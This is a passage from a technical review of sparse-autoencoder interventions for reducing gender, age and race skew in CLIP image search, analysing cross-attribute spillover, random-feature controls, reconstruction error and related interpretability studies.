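| MDBM | Single dimensions, chosen for Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Directions across many dimensions, trained for Cause | 56.5% | 57.3% |
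| MDAS | Directions across many dimensions, trained for Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would get a Disentangle score a little under 50%, because the score averages Cause, which would be near 0, and Iso, which would be close to the model's normal accuracy of about 95%. The SAE features scored about the same. The Disentangle score should therefore always appear with Cause and Iso.

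Training a method to protect the other attributes improved its score, whether the method used dimensions or directions. The selection rule in DeBiasLens has no component that protects other attributes.

For cities, Huang and colleagues also published a full table of how changing each attribute affected the others. Changing the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Even MDAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs. Language and continent could be separated. A failure to isolate an attribute may therefore come from how the model stores it, in which case a better selection method might not help. Iso also varied by layer, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 for the country feature.

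### Testing isolation with classifiers

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller version of RAVEL as one of eight tests for SAEs in language models. This version uses cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and selects SAE features for both Cause and Iso with a learned mask instead of the linear classifier. Directions trained specifically for the task, used as an upper reference, scored 0.87. This score is not comparable with the 60.1% and 65.6% for MDAS because the sets of attributes differ.

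Karvonen and colleagues also point out a weakness in tests of this type. Changing a few strong features can be enough to alter an answer, even if many other features carry the same concept. Zeroing is more demanding, because a concept disappears completely only when researchers have found all the features that carry it. Their targeted probe perturbation test works as follows:

1. For each class, such as a profession, they train a classifier (a "probe") to recognize that class from the model's internal vectors.
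2. They identify the SAE features most relevant to the class.
3. They zero those features and measure the accuracy of the probes for all the classes.

The score is high if zeroing a class's features lowers the accuracy of that class's probe much more than that of the other probes. For example, if zeroing the features for nurses lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe by 25 points and that of the other probes by 2, the features are fairly specific. A related test starts with a probe that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. Karvonen and colleagues zero the features for gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognizing the profession.

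They ran these tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the Matryoshka design did best on RAVEL and on both probe tests when roughly 40 to 200 features were active at a time. It was also the only design that separated concepts better as the dictionary grew. Most others separated them less well, possibly because a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrow features. On Pythia, the Matryoshka design lost its advantage on the gender and profession test.

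This is mildly encouraging for DeBiasLens, which uses a Matryoshka SAE. But scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best with more than 400 active features, and An and colleagues keep only 20 active. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very strict limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature. The numbers don't apply directly to CLIP, whose vectors come from images and have a different length.

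A probe test measures only what information remains in the vectors, and that information can stay almost the same while search results change. To test isolation in CLIP, one could train probes for gender, age and race and report their accuracies in a second cross-attribute table, next to the one for skew.

### Choosing the random features

Without a random control, researchers may credit the selected neurons with an effect that other neurons would also have had. When Huo and colleagues switched off random neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, the vectors for satellite images moved about two-thirds as far as they did when the specialized neurons were switched off.

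The random units should come from the same layer, because the same change can have a different effect earlier or later in the network. They should also be about as active as the selected ones. With about 20 of 4,096 features active at a time, the average feature in DeBiasLens is active for 0.5% of images, whereas the selected ones are active for at least 90% of a group's images. Switching off two random features would therefore have no effect on most images, and the gender features would stand out merely because they are active. Very few features are active that often, so close matching is difficult, but researchers could instead match the average length of the vector that zeroing removes.

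In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the kind of control can change the conclusion in tests of language models. They chose three sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. When they pushed the model's vectors away from all three directions at once, the model failed in strange ways on ordinary tasks. For example, one tomato soup recipe had the usual layout but contained codes in place of real content. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs (9.7%, 95% confidence interval 4.8% to 18.7%).

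Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then tried 50 random directions, scaled to change the vectors' length and angle by about the same amount. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs. The researchers also tried five sets of three unrelated features that were active on ordinary tasks and had a similar combined length and little overlap. The codes appeared in none of the 360 outputs.

However, between 8.3% and 54.2% of the outputs for the unrelated features were too short or heavily repetitive, compared with 4.2% for the original three features. Broken text in general was therefore not specific to the original features, although the codes were. On Llama-3.1-8B, pushing against three selected features broke 20.8% of the outputs on ordinary tasks, while random directions broke none. That gap doesn't show that the selected features are special, because other active features might also break the text. A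 control for CLIP should therefore include real, active features with no known link to the target, as well as random directions.

### Separating the features from the autoencoder

Running DeBiasLens with the same mixing weight but no features switched off measures the effect of the reconstruction term alone. In the invented table, switching off random features lowered gender skew by 2.0 points. If reconstruction alone lowered it by 1.5, then switching off random features contributed 0.5, and choosing the gender features instead contributed the remaining 7.0 of their total reduction. Without this run, one might attribute that 1.5 points to switching features off.

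In their probe tests, Karvonen and colleagues calculated the SAE's reconstruction error, zeroed the chosen features and then added the error back, so that only zeroing those features changed the vector. They did not add the error back in their RAVEL test because doing so often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

### Matching the strength

Spillover depends on an intervention's strength. In RAVEL, letting a method change more dimensions generally raised Cause, the score for changing the target attribute, and lowered Iso, the score for leaving other attributes unchanged. Suppose one method lowers gender skew by 9 points and age skew by 2, and another lowers them by 3 and 0.5. The second method has less spillover, but it might have more than the first if researchers raised its strength until gender skew also fell by 9 points. Researchers can run both methods at several strengths and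 compare their effects on age skew for the same reduction in gender skew.

It is not obvious how to compare the strength of two interventions that change a model in different ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using Gemma and Llama language models and pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". Copying the values of a fixed group of SAE features from one sentence into the other can reverse which next word the model prefers. They calculated these values both with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate least-squares fit, then rescaled the least-squares version to match the encoder version.

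Zhang and colleagues compared two main ways of rescaling the encoder and least-squares versions of the intervention. Norm matching gives both versions the same total length. KL calibration gives them the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. The researchers then measured how much the two versions still differed in their effect on the preference between the two answers. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference was 0.181 after norm matching and 0.021 after KL calibration. The encoder version reversed the preference in 175 cases. Of those, the least-squares version failed to reverse it in 11 after norm matching and in none after KL calibration.

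The controls ranked differently in a small test with "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B. On 24 inputs, matching the length separately at each word position left an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL calibration and 0.085 for matching the total length. Zhang and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval for this comparison, so it is weak evidence for preferring one control, but it shows that a result for one grammatical task may not hold for another.

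KL calibration also requires running the model on the test inputs to choose the strength, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool. They measure how closely two versions of an intervention agree and do not test whether either version spares other concepts. Researchers working with CLIP should state which quantity they matched between the intervention and its control. A random control with the same change in vector length may change the search ranking much less than the gender features do, and comparing them at an equal change in ranking could give a different estimate of spillover.

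### New data and repeated runs

A feature can fit the images that researchers used to select it and fail on others. The same problem appears in RAVEL, where Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read attributes from Llama2-7B's vectors. The classifiers predicted the year of birth perfectly for laureates in the training data, even with new prompts, but were right only 1% of the time for new laureates. They had learned facts about particular people rather than a general way to read a birth year. Classifiers for gender were still 93% accurate on new laureates.

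A test of DeBiasLens should likewise use different photographs from those used to select the features, ideally from another dataset. Researchers should also choose its settings without using the test images. If they choose the mixing weight that gives the best gender score on those images, that score will overstate the effect on new ones.

Repeated random draws show how much a score varies by chance. If the gender features were no different from random ones, the probability that they would lower age skew more than each of 20 random sets would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. With a single random set, it would be 1 in 2.

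Confidence intervals also need to account for outputs that are not independent. In one test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had 96 outputs from only eight prompts. An ordinary 95% interval for a rate of 87.5% ran from 79.4% to 92.7%. When they resampled whole prompts, it widened to between 77.1% and 96.9%. CLIP searches have a similar problem, because the same photographs can appear in the results for many occupations.

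### Why top-activating images are not enough

Researchers often label a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. For an SAE feature, these images depend on the encoder, but the effect of zeroing the feature also depends on its decoder vector, which has separate weights. If the bearded men in the training images tend to be older, a feature could respond to beards while its decoder vector points partly toward older age. Its top images would all show beards, but zeroing it would also change how CLIP represents age.

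Later layers also affect the outcome, and other features may carry enough of the same information to hide the effect of removing one. The images that activate a neuron most strongly are also an unusual sample. For example, the flags that most strongly activated Goh and colleagues' East Africa neuron were not typical of its responses.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how well a label based on the texts that activate a feature predicts the feature's effect. Texts that strongly activated one Qwen feature contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label predicts the effect, strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers. When they asked the model about its own nature, it gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers with no intervention, 34.4% with the feature strengthened and 0% at twice that strength. The model switched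 to a contemplative voice instead, but it also repeated itself a lot. Only 12 of 96 answers at the lower strength passed a check for repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the intervention.

The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. Suppressing a feature with a similar label lowered the rate of disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label, but it also had an effect unrelated to the label, raising the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Of these answers, 88.9% passed the repetition check.

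Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched 50 Qwen features for similar switches but confirmed no others. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the strengths they needed, so they do not estimate how common the problem is. They also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that in language models, features that respond clearly to a concept in the input often have little effect on that concept in the output.

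A label based on a feature's top images is therefore a hypothesis about what will happen when researchers switch the feature off, and the cross-attribute table can test it. If the label "older people" is right, switching the feature off should change the results in the age row, and change those in the gender and race rows no more than the random control does.

### Predicting side effects in advance

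Filling in a table for every candidate feature takes many runs. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether cheap measurements could rule out the worst candidates beforehand. The study covers 300 SAE features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's decoder vector to the model's activations and calculated

$$\text{Collateral per effect}=\frac{\text{number of later features that change by more than 0.05}}{\text{size of the change in the model's output scores}}$$

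using averages over many texts for both numbers. A second measure, stability, is high when a feature pushes the output in the same direction from one text to the next.

The predictions use only information available before the intervention, such as how often a feature is active together with others, how directly it affects the output words, and how close its decoder vector is to its nearest neighbors. Together, these measurements predicted how features would rank by the number of later features they disturbed, with correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

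Duan then used the predictions to select "clean" and "messy" groups of 25 to 32 features each and tested them on new texts. The results for the main selection method in each model were:

| Model | Collateral per effect, predicted clean | Collateral per effect, predicted messy | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3.486 | 4.010 | −13% | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.682 | 0.707 | −4% | 0.62 |
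| Gemma-2-2B | 0.433 | 0.450 | −4% | 0.0018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.209 | 0.281 | −26% | 0.00013 |

The reduction in collateral change was clearest in Llama, where the clean and messy features also had nearly the same effect on the output. In GPT-2, the difference in collateral change was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and it shrank when Duan doubled the intervention strength. Stability improved in GPT-2 and Pythia but not significantly in Gemma or Llama. Even in Llama, the clean features caused about three-quarters as much collateral change as the messy ones, so this screening reduces side effects but leaves most of them.

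The best single predictor of collateral changes also differed between models. In GPT-2, it was how closely a feature's decoder vector resembled its neighbors, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama, it was the feature's direct effect on the output words, which predicted collateral changes about as well as decoder similarity did in GPT-2. Both predictors would need to be tested in CLIP before anyone relied on them there.

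Calculating the cosine similarity between a gender feature's decoder vector and those of the age and race features before switching anything off would take little compute. A high value would warn of spillover, but a low value would not rule it out, because the gender feature could overlap with age information that the selected age features do not carry. Duan's collateral measure also counts every later feature equally, whatever it represents, so a feature with a low score could still have most of its side effects on age.

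## What happens to age and race when CLIP's gender neurons are switched off, and the reverse?

An and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They targeted gender, age and race in turn and measured the skew of all three attributes each time. They used the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, the smaller of the two CLIP models in their main results, and searched the FairFace evaluation photographs. They switched off the SAE features that the DeBiasLens rule selects and, as a control, features chosen at random.

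### The cross-attribute scores

An and colleagues used two mixing weights, α = 1.0 (full replacement) and α = 0.6 (their usual setting). The scores are MaxSkew multiplied by 100.

| Measured attribute | α | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Gender | 0.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
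| Age | 1.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Age | 0.6 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race | 1.0 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |
| Race | 0.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

Subtracting the random score in each row gives:

| Measured attribute | α | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Gender | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
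| Age | 1.0 | −0.2 | −17.4 | −2.3 |
| Age | 0.6 | −0.2 | −12.6 | −0.9 |
| Race | 1.0 | −0.8 | +5.4 | −14.1 |
| Race | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −5.2 |

The age and race features had strong effects on their own attributes. At α = 1.0, switching off the age features lowered age skew by 17.4 points more than switching off random features did. For race, the difference was 14.1 points. For gender, it was only 0.1 points, or about half a photograph in a single search with 1,000 results.

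An and colleagues write that switching off the targeted features "consistently yields significantly lower bias scores" than switching off random ones. The results support this for age and race. For gender, the gap is 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the table gives one value per cell, so it doesn't show how much the score varies between random draws. One clue to that variation is that what appears to be the same gender intervention at α = 0.6 scores 14.2 in their main results and 13.9 in this table. That difference is larger than the gap between gender features and random features.

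They also describe the gender features as specific, since switching them off hardly changed age or race skew. But these features hardly changed gender skew either, so they would probably have left age and race alone even if they weren't specific. With the random control subtracted, the age features at α = 1.0 changed age skew 5.1 times as much as they changed gender and race skew on average. The same ratio is 9.4 for the race features and 0.2 for the gender features. The experiment is good evidence that the age and race features are partly isolated, but it can't show whether the gender features are.

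Random features are a weak control because they are rarely active. The gender and race features are a better one, since they passed the same activity threshold as the age features. Switching them off lowered age skew by only 0.2 and 2.3 points more, respectively, than switching off random features. So the large effect of the age features is not just a result of removing very active features. The same comparison supports the race result, although the gender intervention removes fewer features than the other two.

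The age features also had the largest side effects. They lowered gender skew more than the gender features did, and at α = 1.0 they raised race skew by 5.4 points. In a list of 1,000 results, the age features removed about 44 more photographs of the most over-represented age group than random features did. They also removed about 8 of the more common gender and added about 14 of the most over-represented race group. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over many prompts.

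### How much of the reduction comes from the autoencoder

Gender skew was 14.1 at α = 0.6 even when An and colleagues switched off random features. Judging whether that is a large reduction requires unmodified CLIP's score on the same prompts, which the table does not name. A separate table lists how far each intervention lowered each score. Adding these reductions to the α = 0.6 scores gives consistent starting values across all nine cases: 21.9 for gender, 101.2 for age and 62.2 for race. For gender skew, the sum is 13.9 + 8.0 = 21.9 with the gender features off and 13.8 + 8.1 = 21.9 with the age features off.

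In the main results, unmodified CLIP scores 21.9 for gender on prompts with adjectives. It scores 33.5 on occupations, 19.8 on activities and 32.5 on stereotypes such as those used in earlier debiasing studies. The cross-attribute experiment therefore almost certainly used the adjective prompts, and its results can be compared with the unmodified model:

| Attribute | Unmodified CLIP | Random features off, α = 0.6 | Its own features off, α = 0.6 | Share of the reduction that also occurs with random features |
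|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 98% |
| Age | 101.2 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 30% |
| Race | 62.2 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 19% |

At α = 1.0, the shares are 99% for gender, 39% for age and 25% for race. Because random features are so rarely active, their results should be close to the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error alone. A run with every feature on would measure that effect directly. On the available numbers, nearly all of the drop in gender skew on adjective prompts comes from passing the image vectors through the SAE, and selecting gender features adds almost nothing. For age and race, most of the drop depends on the selected features.

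An and colleagues report different baselines when they vary α to study the trade-off with general ability. At α = 0, which should be unmodified CLIP, the gender score is 18.8 for the image encoder and 16.7 for the text encoder. These scores differ from each other and from 21.9, and the paper doesn't explain why. They may come from different images or prompt templates. At α = 0.6, the scores are 14.2 and 7.1, which match the main results for adjectives. The conclusion about gender doesn't depend on which baseline is right, because random features would still account for 4.7 points of the 4.9-point drop from 18.8, or 96%.

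Gender skew stays stable across selection thresholds, which fits this explanation. An and colleagues also found that switching off only the top feature for each group worked about as well as switching off every feature that passed the threshold. They take this to mean that the features neither interfere with nor reinforce each other. But the number of gender features switched off would also make little difference if the reconstruction causes nearly all of the change in gender skew.

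The reconstruction itself changes which ages CLIP retrieves, even when the features switched off are chosen at random. With random features off at α = 1.0, the age score fell to 90.1, from 101.2 for unmodified CLIP. A random ranking would score about 102.6, so the reconstruction does not simply make the ranking random. At a score of 90.1, people aged 20 to 29 made up at most about 27% of the results, averaged over prompts, although they make up 31% of the collection. With the age features off, their share fell further, to at most about 23%.

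### The main gender results and other photographs

The main results for gender cover four kinds of prompt and the two CLIP models. In the table below, "both" means An and colleagues applied the method separately to the image encoder and the text encoder.

| Model and encoder changed | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unmodified | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
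| ViT-B/16, image | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16, text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16, both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L/14@336, unmodified | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14@336, image | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336, text | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336, both | 16.2 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |

Skew fell in most cases, often by a lot. The only comparison with random features is for the image encoder of ViT-B/16 on adjective prompts, where random features did almost as well. Changing the same encoder had no benefit on activity prompts. It lowered gender skew by 12 points on occupation prompts, but without a random-feature comparison, it is unclear how much of that drop came from the gender features. This may not matter to a company that only wants a lower gender score, but such a company also has other options, such as Bend-VLM, which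 adjusts the vectors separately for each query and scored between 9.1 and 10.8 on all four kinds of prompt with ViT-B/16.

An and colleagues also tested DeBiasLens on PATA and PAIRS, two image collections that do not overlap with FairFace. DeBiasLens lowered CLIP's mean gender skew over the eight combinations of collection and prompt type from 18.16 to 12.14. Skew fell in seven of the eight combinations but rose from 10.2 to 11.9 for activity prompts on PATA.

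They conclude that their neurons represent a universal demographic concept and are not overfitted to FairFace. The results show that the method as a whole still works on new photographs. But the reconstruction error would also carry over to new photographs, so without random features for comparison, this test provides little evidence about the gender neurons. It also covers only gender, so it doesn't show whether the isolation of the age and race features carries over.

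### The same operation with a different autoencoder

Zeroing features and rebuilding the vector does not always reduce skew. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried it on the same CLIP model with an SAE they trained on about 37 million general images. They measured gender skew on CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair color, and AUC in the worst-served group, such as blonde women. AUC is a classification score that is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

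Features were chosen in two main ways. One method trains a linear classifier to predict gender and takes the features with the largest weights. The other, called Stylist, takes the features whose values differ most between pictures of men and pictures of women. The skew scores here are multiplied by 100 to match those above.

| Features chosen by | Intervention | Gender skew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
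| None | None | 29.4 | 0.755 |
| Linear classifier | Zero the features and rebuild | 57.4 | – |
| Stylist | Zero the features and rebuild | 26.3 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Remove one direction from the original vector | 23.5 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Remove one adjusted direction from the original vector | 26.1 | 0.752 |

With features from the linear classifier, zeroing and reconstruction almost doubled the skew, although the result varied widely between runs (a spread of 17.9 points). With features from Stylist, the same procedure lowered skew slightly but left performance for the worst-served group close to chance. Reconstruction helped in the DeBiasLens experiment, but it therefore may not help with another SAE. An and colleagues trained their SAE on FairFace and also searched FairFace images.

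The methods in the last two rows of the table don't rebuild CLIP's vector. Bărbălau and colleagues combined the encoder weights of the selected features into one direction and removed that direction from the original vector. This lowered skew more than zeroing did and preserved more of the AUC. In the last row, they adjusted the direction to protect performance, which kept the AUC almost unchanged but reduced skew less. These results suggest that much of the damage to performance comes from rebuilding the vector. However, they did not measure age or race skew, and they say their work does not address cases where reducing one bias amplifies another.

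### Age features and race skew

In the DeBiasLens table, switching off CLIP's age features lowers race skew at one mixing weight (α) and raises it at another. At the usual setting, α = 0.6, race skew fell from 62.2 in unmodified CLIP to 59.1, which is 1.9 points lower than with random features off (61.0). With full replacement, α = 1.0, it rose to 63.0, which is 5.4 points higher than with random features off (57.6).

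A test at a single mixing weight could therefore support either conclusion about the side effect. The reversal might be partly noise, but the 5.4-point increase is much larger than any effect of the gender features in the table. The reversal may also occur because MaxSkew tracks only the most over-represented group.

Suppose that, as α rises from 0 to 1, one race group's share of the results falls steadily from 26.6% to 25.3%, while another's rises steadily from 24.0% to 26.8%. The larger of the two shares is 26.6% at α = 0, 25.8% at α = 0.6 and 26.8% at α = 1.0. These correspond to scores of about 62, 59 and 63, the same pattern as in the experiment. Here the age features move each group's share in only one direction, and the score falls and then rises above its starting value only because a different group becomes the largest. Checking whether this happened in the experiment would require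 the shares of all seven groups, not just the score.

### Age features and gender skew

Switching off the age features lowered gender skew from 10.6 to 9.2 at α = 1.0. An and colleagues attribute this drop to uneven gender ratios within FairFace's age groups, notably among people aged 20 to 29, and to the fact that ten of the 25 age features respond more to one gender.

Under the first explanation, gender skew could change even if the age features carried no information about gender. Suppose 60% of the people aged 20 to 29 in the collection are women, compared with 46% of everyone else. Replacing 44 photographs of people in their twenties with 44 of other ages would then remove about 6 women from the results. If women were over-represented to begin with, gender skew would fall by almost as much as it did in the experiment. To rule this out, researchers could measure gender skew in a collection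 with equal numbers of men and women in every age group.

To test the second explanation, An and colleagues left the ten gender-skewed features on and switched off the other age features at α = 1.0. Compared with switching off all the age features, this left gender skew 0.6 higher and age skew 5.3 higher. (They write these differences as percentages, as they do elsewhere for differences in points.) They conclude that the ten features are age features, since leaving them on raised age skew far more than gender skew.

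That conclusion is reasonable, but by the same numbers, the ten features seem to explain less than half of the spillover. If the full set was the same as in the cross-attribute experiment, the ten features account for 0.6 of the 1.4-point effect on gender skew and 5.3 of the 17.4-point effect on age skew. The remaining 0.8 points of the gender effect would come from features that An and colleagues did not classify as gender-skewed, or from the correlation in the collection. The two sets may differ, because the main method switches off one feature for each of FairFace's nine age groups, whereas this analysis covers 25 features.

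The gender-skewed features seem to have a larger side effect on gender skew than the others. They lowered gender skew by about 0.11 points for each point they lowered age skew, compared with 0.07 for the rest. Leaving them out would make the intervention somewhat more specific but would also remove almost a third of its effect on age skew.

### The cost of a higher mixing weight

The results at α = 1.0 show the strongest effects on age and race, but at that setting the image encoder is badly damaged. An and colleagues measured gender skew and accuracy on Imagenette at seven mixing weights:

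| α | Gender skew, image encoder | Imagenette, image encoder | Gender skew, text encoder | Imagenette, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 99.3% | 12.8 | 99.0% |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0% | 8.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 98.5% | 7.4 | 98.9% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 13.2 | 87.8% |

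For the image encoder, raising α from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered gender skew by only 3.6 points but lowered accuracy by 38.4 points. An and colleagues chose 0.6 to balance the two. They based that choice on the same scores they report as results, so those scores may be slightly optimistic.

The specificity results at α = 0.6 therefore matter more to anyone who wants to use the model afterwards. At that setting, the age features still lowered age skew by 12.6 points more than random features did, with smaller side effects than at α = 1.0. The race features lowered race skew by 5.2 points more than random features did, about a third of their effect at α = 1.0. An and colleagues did not publish Imagenette scores for the age and race interventions. Reconstruction error is the same whichever features are off, so the drop in score is probably similar, but this is an assumption.

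In the text encoder, gender skew fell until α reached 0.6 and then almost doubled. The intervention may have overshot, so that a search that started with too many men ended with too many women. MaxSkew could rise again in that case because, with two genders, it is the same for a list with 57% men as for one with 57% women. Or the intervention may have damaged the text vectors more generally. The share of women in each search's results would distinguish the two explanations.

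### Gender features in the text encoder

An and colleagues report that the gender features in ViT-B/16's text encoder are more specific than those in its image encoder. Switching off the text features lowered gender skew and had almost no effect on other attributes such as age. This result is more informative than the one for the image encoder because the intervention as a whole had a large effect on gender skew, which fell from 21.9 to 7.1 on adjective prompts. An and colleagues see this difference between the encoders as support for the view that image features are more entangled than text features.

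However, this experiment tests only how switching off gender features affects age skew. The text encoder's SAE was trained on image captions labeled for gender but not for age or race, so researchers can't use those captions to select age features and measure the effect on gender skew. In the image encoder, switching off age features affected gender skew more than the reverse.

It is also unclear how much the gender features contribute to the reduction. These features are active for captions about men or women, such as "A man holding a soccer ball in a field". A neutral query like "A photo of a CEO" may activate them weakly or not at all. If they are inactive, the whole change in the query's vector comes from reconstruction. If they are active, that would be evidence that CLIP had added gender to a neutral phrase, and zeroing them would correct that directly. Measuring their activation on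 the test prompts would show which is the case.

The text encoder's advantage disappeared in the larger model, ViT-L/14@336, where changing the image encoder reduced gender skew more on all four kinds of prompt. Changing the text encoder increased skew on activity prompts, from 23.2 to 26.9. An and colleagues suggest that the larger model's higher image resolution explains the difference, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

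Changing both encoders usually gave a result between those of changing each one alone. On stereotype prompts in the larger model, however, changing both gave a higher skew (24.2) than changing either alone (11.2 and 21.2). The effects of the two gender interventions are therefore not simply additive.

### What the rebuilt vectors still contain

The classifiers that An and colleagues trained for gender and race kept most of their accuracy on the rebuilt vectors. With age added, the results were:

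| Vector | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Race accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 55.6% | 71.0% |
| Mixture, α = 0.6 | 95.2% | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Fully rebuilt | 92.7% | 51.4% | 62.6% |

Gender accuracy fell the least. Always guessing the most common group would be right about 50% of the time for gender, 31% for age and 19% for race. Full reconstruction removed about 7% of the classifier's advantage over this baseline for gender, 17% for age and 16% for race. The table does not show which features, if any, were switched off. If the gender features were off, the intervention removed a smaller share of the information about gender than about age or race. If none were off, reconstruction alone caused these losses.

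Either way, gender remains easy to read, which helps explain why removing two features had so little effect on the search results. In a related study, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that setting the individual coordinates most correlated with an attribute to neutral values fails partly because the features are entangled.

An and colleagues offer a different interpretation. They argue that bias persists in the rebuilt vectors but no longer lies along one fixed direction. Their argument starts from the fact that the SAE uses a different set of active features for each picture. For a given active set A, the rebuilt vector is a linear function of the original one, with a matrix M_A that depends on the set:

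$$\hat v=M_A\,v+c_A$$

They then state that a single direction w could separate the groups in all pictures only if its product with every such matrix were the same, meaning wᵀM_A = wᵀM_B for any two active sets A and B. This would almost never be true, so they conclude that no single direction can consistently separate social attributes in the rebuilt vectors.

The condition is stricter than classification requires. A direction separates women from men if women's pictures score above some cutoff and men's score below it, even if the scores within each group differ. If a woman's picture scores 2 with one active set and 5 with another, a cutoff of 0 classifies it correctly both times. The argument therefore does not rule out a direction that works for most pictures, and some simple pattern in the vectors still identifies gender with 92.7% accuracy.

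An intervention may still have worked even if a classifier can easily read the concept from the vectors. In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers could predict profession, gender and race almost perfectly from both the original vectors of CLIP's text encoder and the SAE features. They then trained a classifier for profession and tested how much its output scores revealed about gender or race. A separation score of 0% means the output scores revealed all the gender or race information in the vectors, and 100% means they revealed none.

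The original vectors scored as low as 5% to 15%. The SAE features scored 1.7 to 2.6 times as high for gender and 5.6 to 5.7 times as high for race, so the SAE kept the information but made it easier to use profession without using gender or race. Guimard and colleagues did not test whether the SAE separates gender from age. A similar test of the image encoder could train an age classifier and measure how well its scores predict gender before and after the SAE. This would show whether the age features' effect on gender skew comes from the rebuilt vectors or from the mix of people in the collection.

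## Do attention heads or text-side features separate attributes more cleanly?

An and colleagues switched off SAE features computed from CLIP's final image vector. Other researchers have intervened on attention heads inside the image encoder, which avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Others change the text vector, and An and colleagues found that this greatly reduced gender skew with little effect on age. The best evidence on heads shows an effect on gender, but the head with the largest effect is also among those selected for age. Studies of text features have mostly tested whether gender or race can be separated from occupation, not from each other.

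### How an image vector splits into head outputs

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them in a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final vector is a sum. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, write it as

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=e_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}(I)+\sum_{l}m_l(I)$$

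Here e₀, c_{l,h} and m_l are the contributions of the encoder's starting values, head h in layer l, and layer l's feed-forward block. Each head sums over the patches, weighted by how much it attends to each one, and converts the result into a vector in the space that CLIP shares with text. The model in this study, a ViT-L-14 trained on the public LAION-2B collection, has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all.

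The score between an image and a text vector t splits in the same way, because the dot product of a sum with t is the sum of the dot products. The term ⟨c_{l,h}, t⟩ is how much one head raises or lowers the score for that text. CLIP also divides the total by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same for every occupation compared with a given photograph, so it doesn't affect which occupation scores highest.

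Yasser and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over all photographs. Suppose a photograph shows a female doctor. One head contributes 0.06 to the score for "nurse" and 0.01 to the score for "doctor", and everything else contributes 0.20 to "nurse" and 0.22 to "doctor". CLIP predicts "nurse", by 0.26 to 0.23. If the head's average contributions are 0.03 and 0.02, ablating it changes the scores to 0.23 for "nurse" and 0.24 for "doctor", so CLIP predicts "doctor" instead. The method replaces only the head's direct contribution to the scores, so the head's effects through later layers remain.

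### Selecting heads for gender and age

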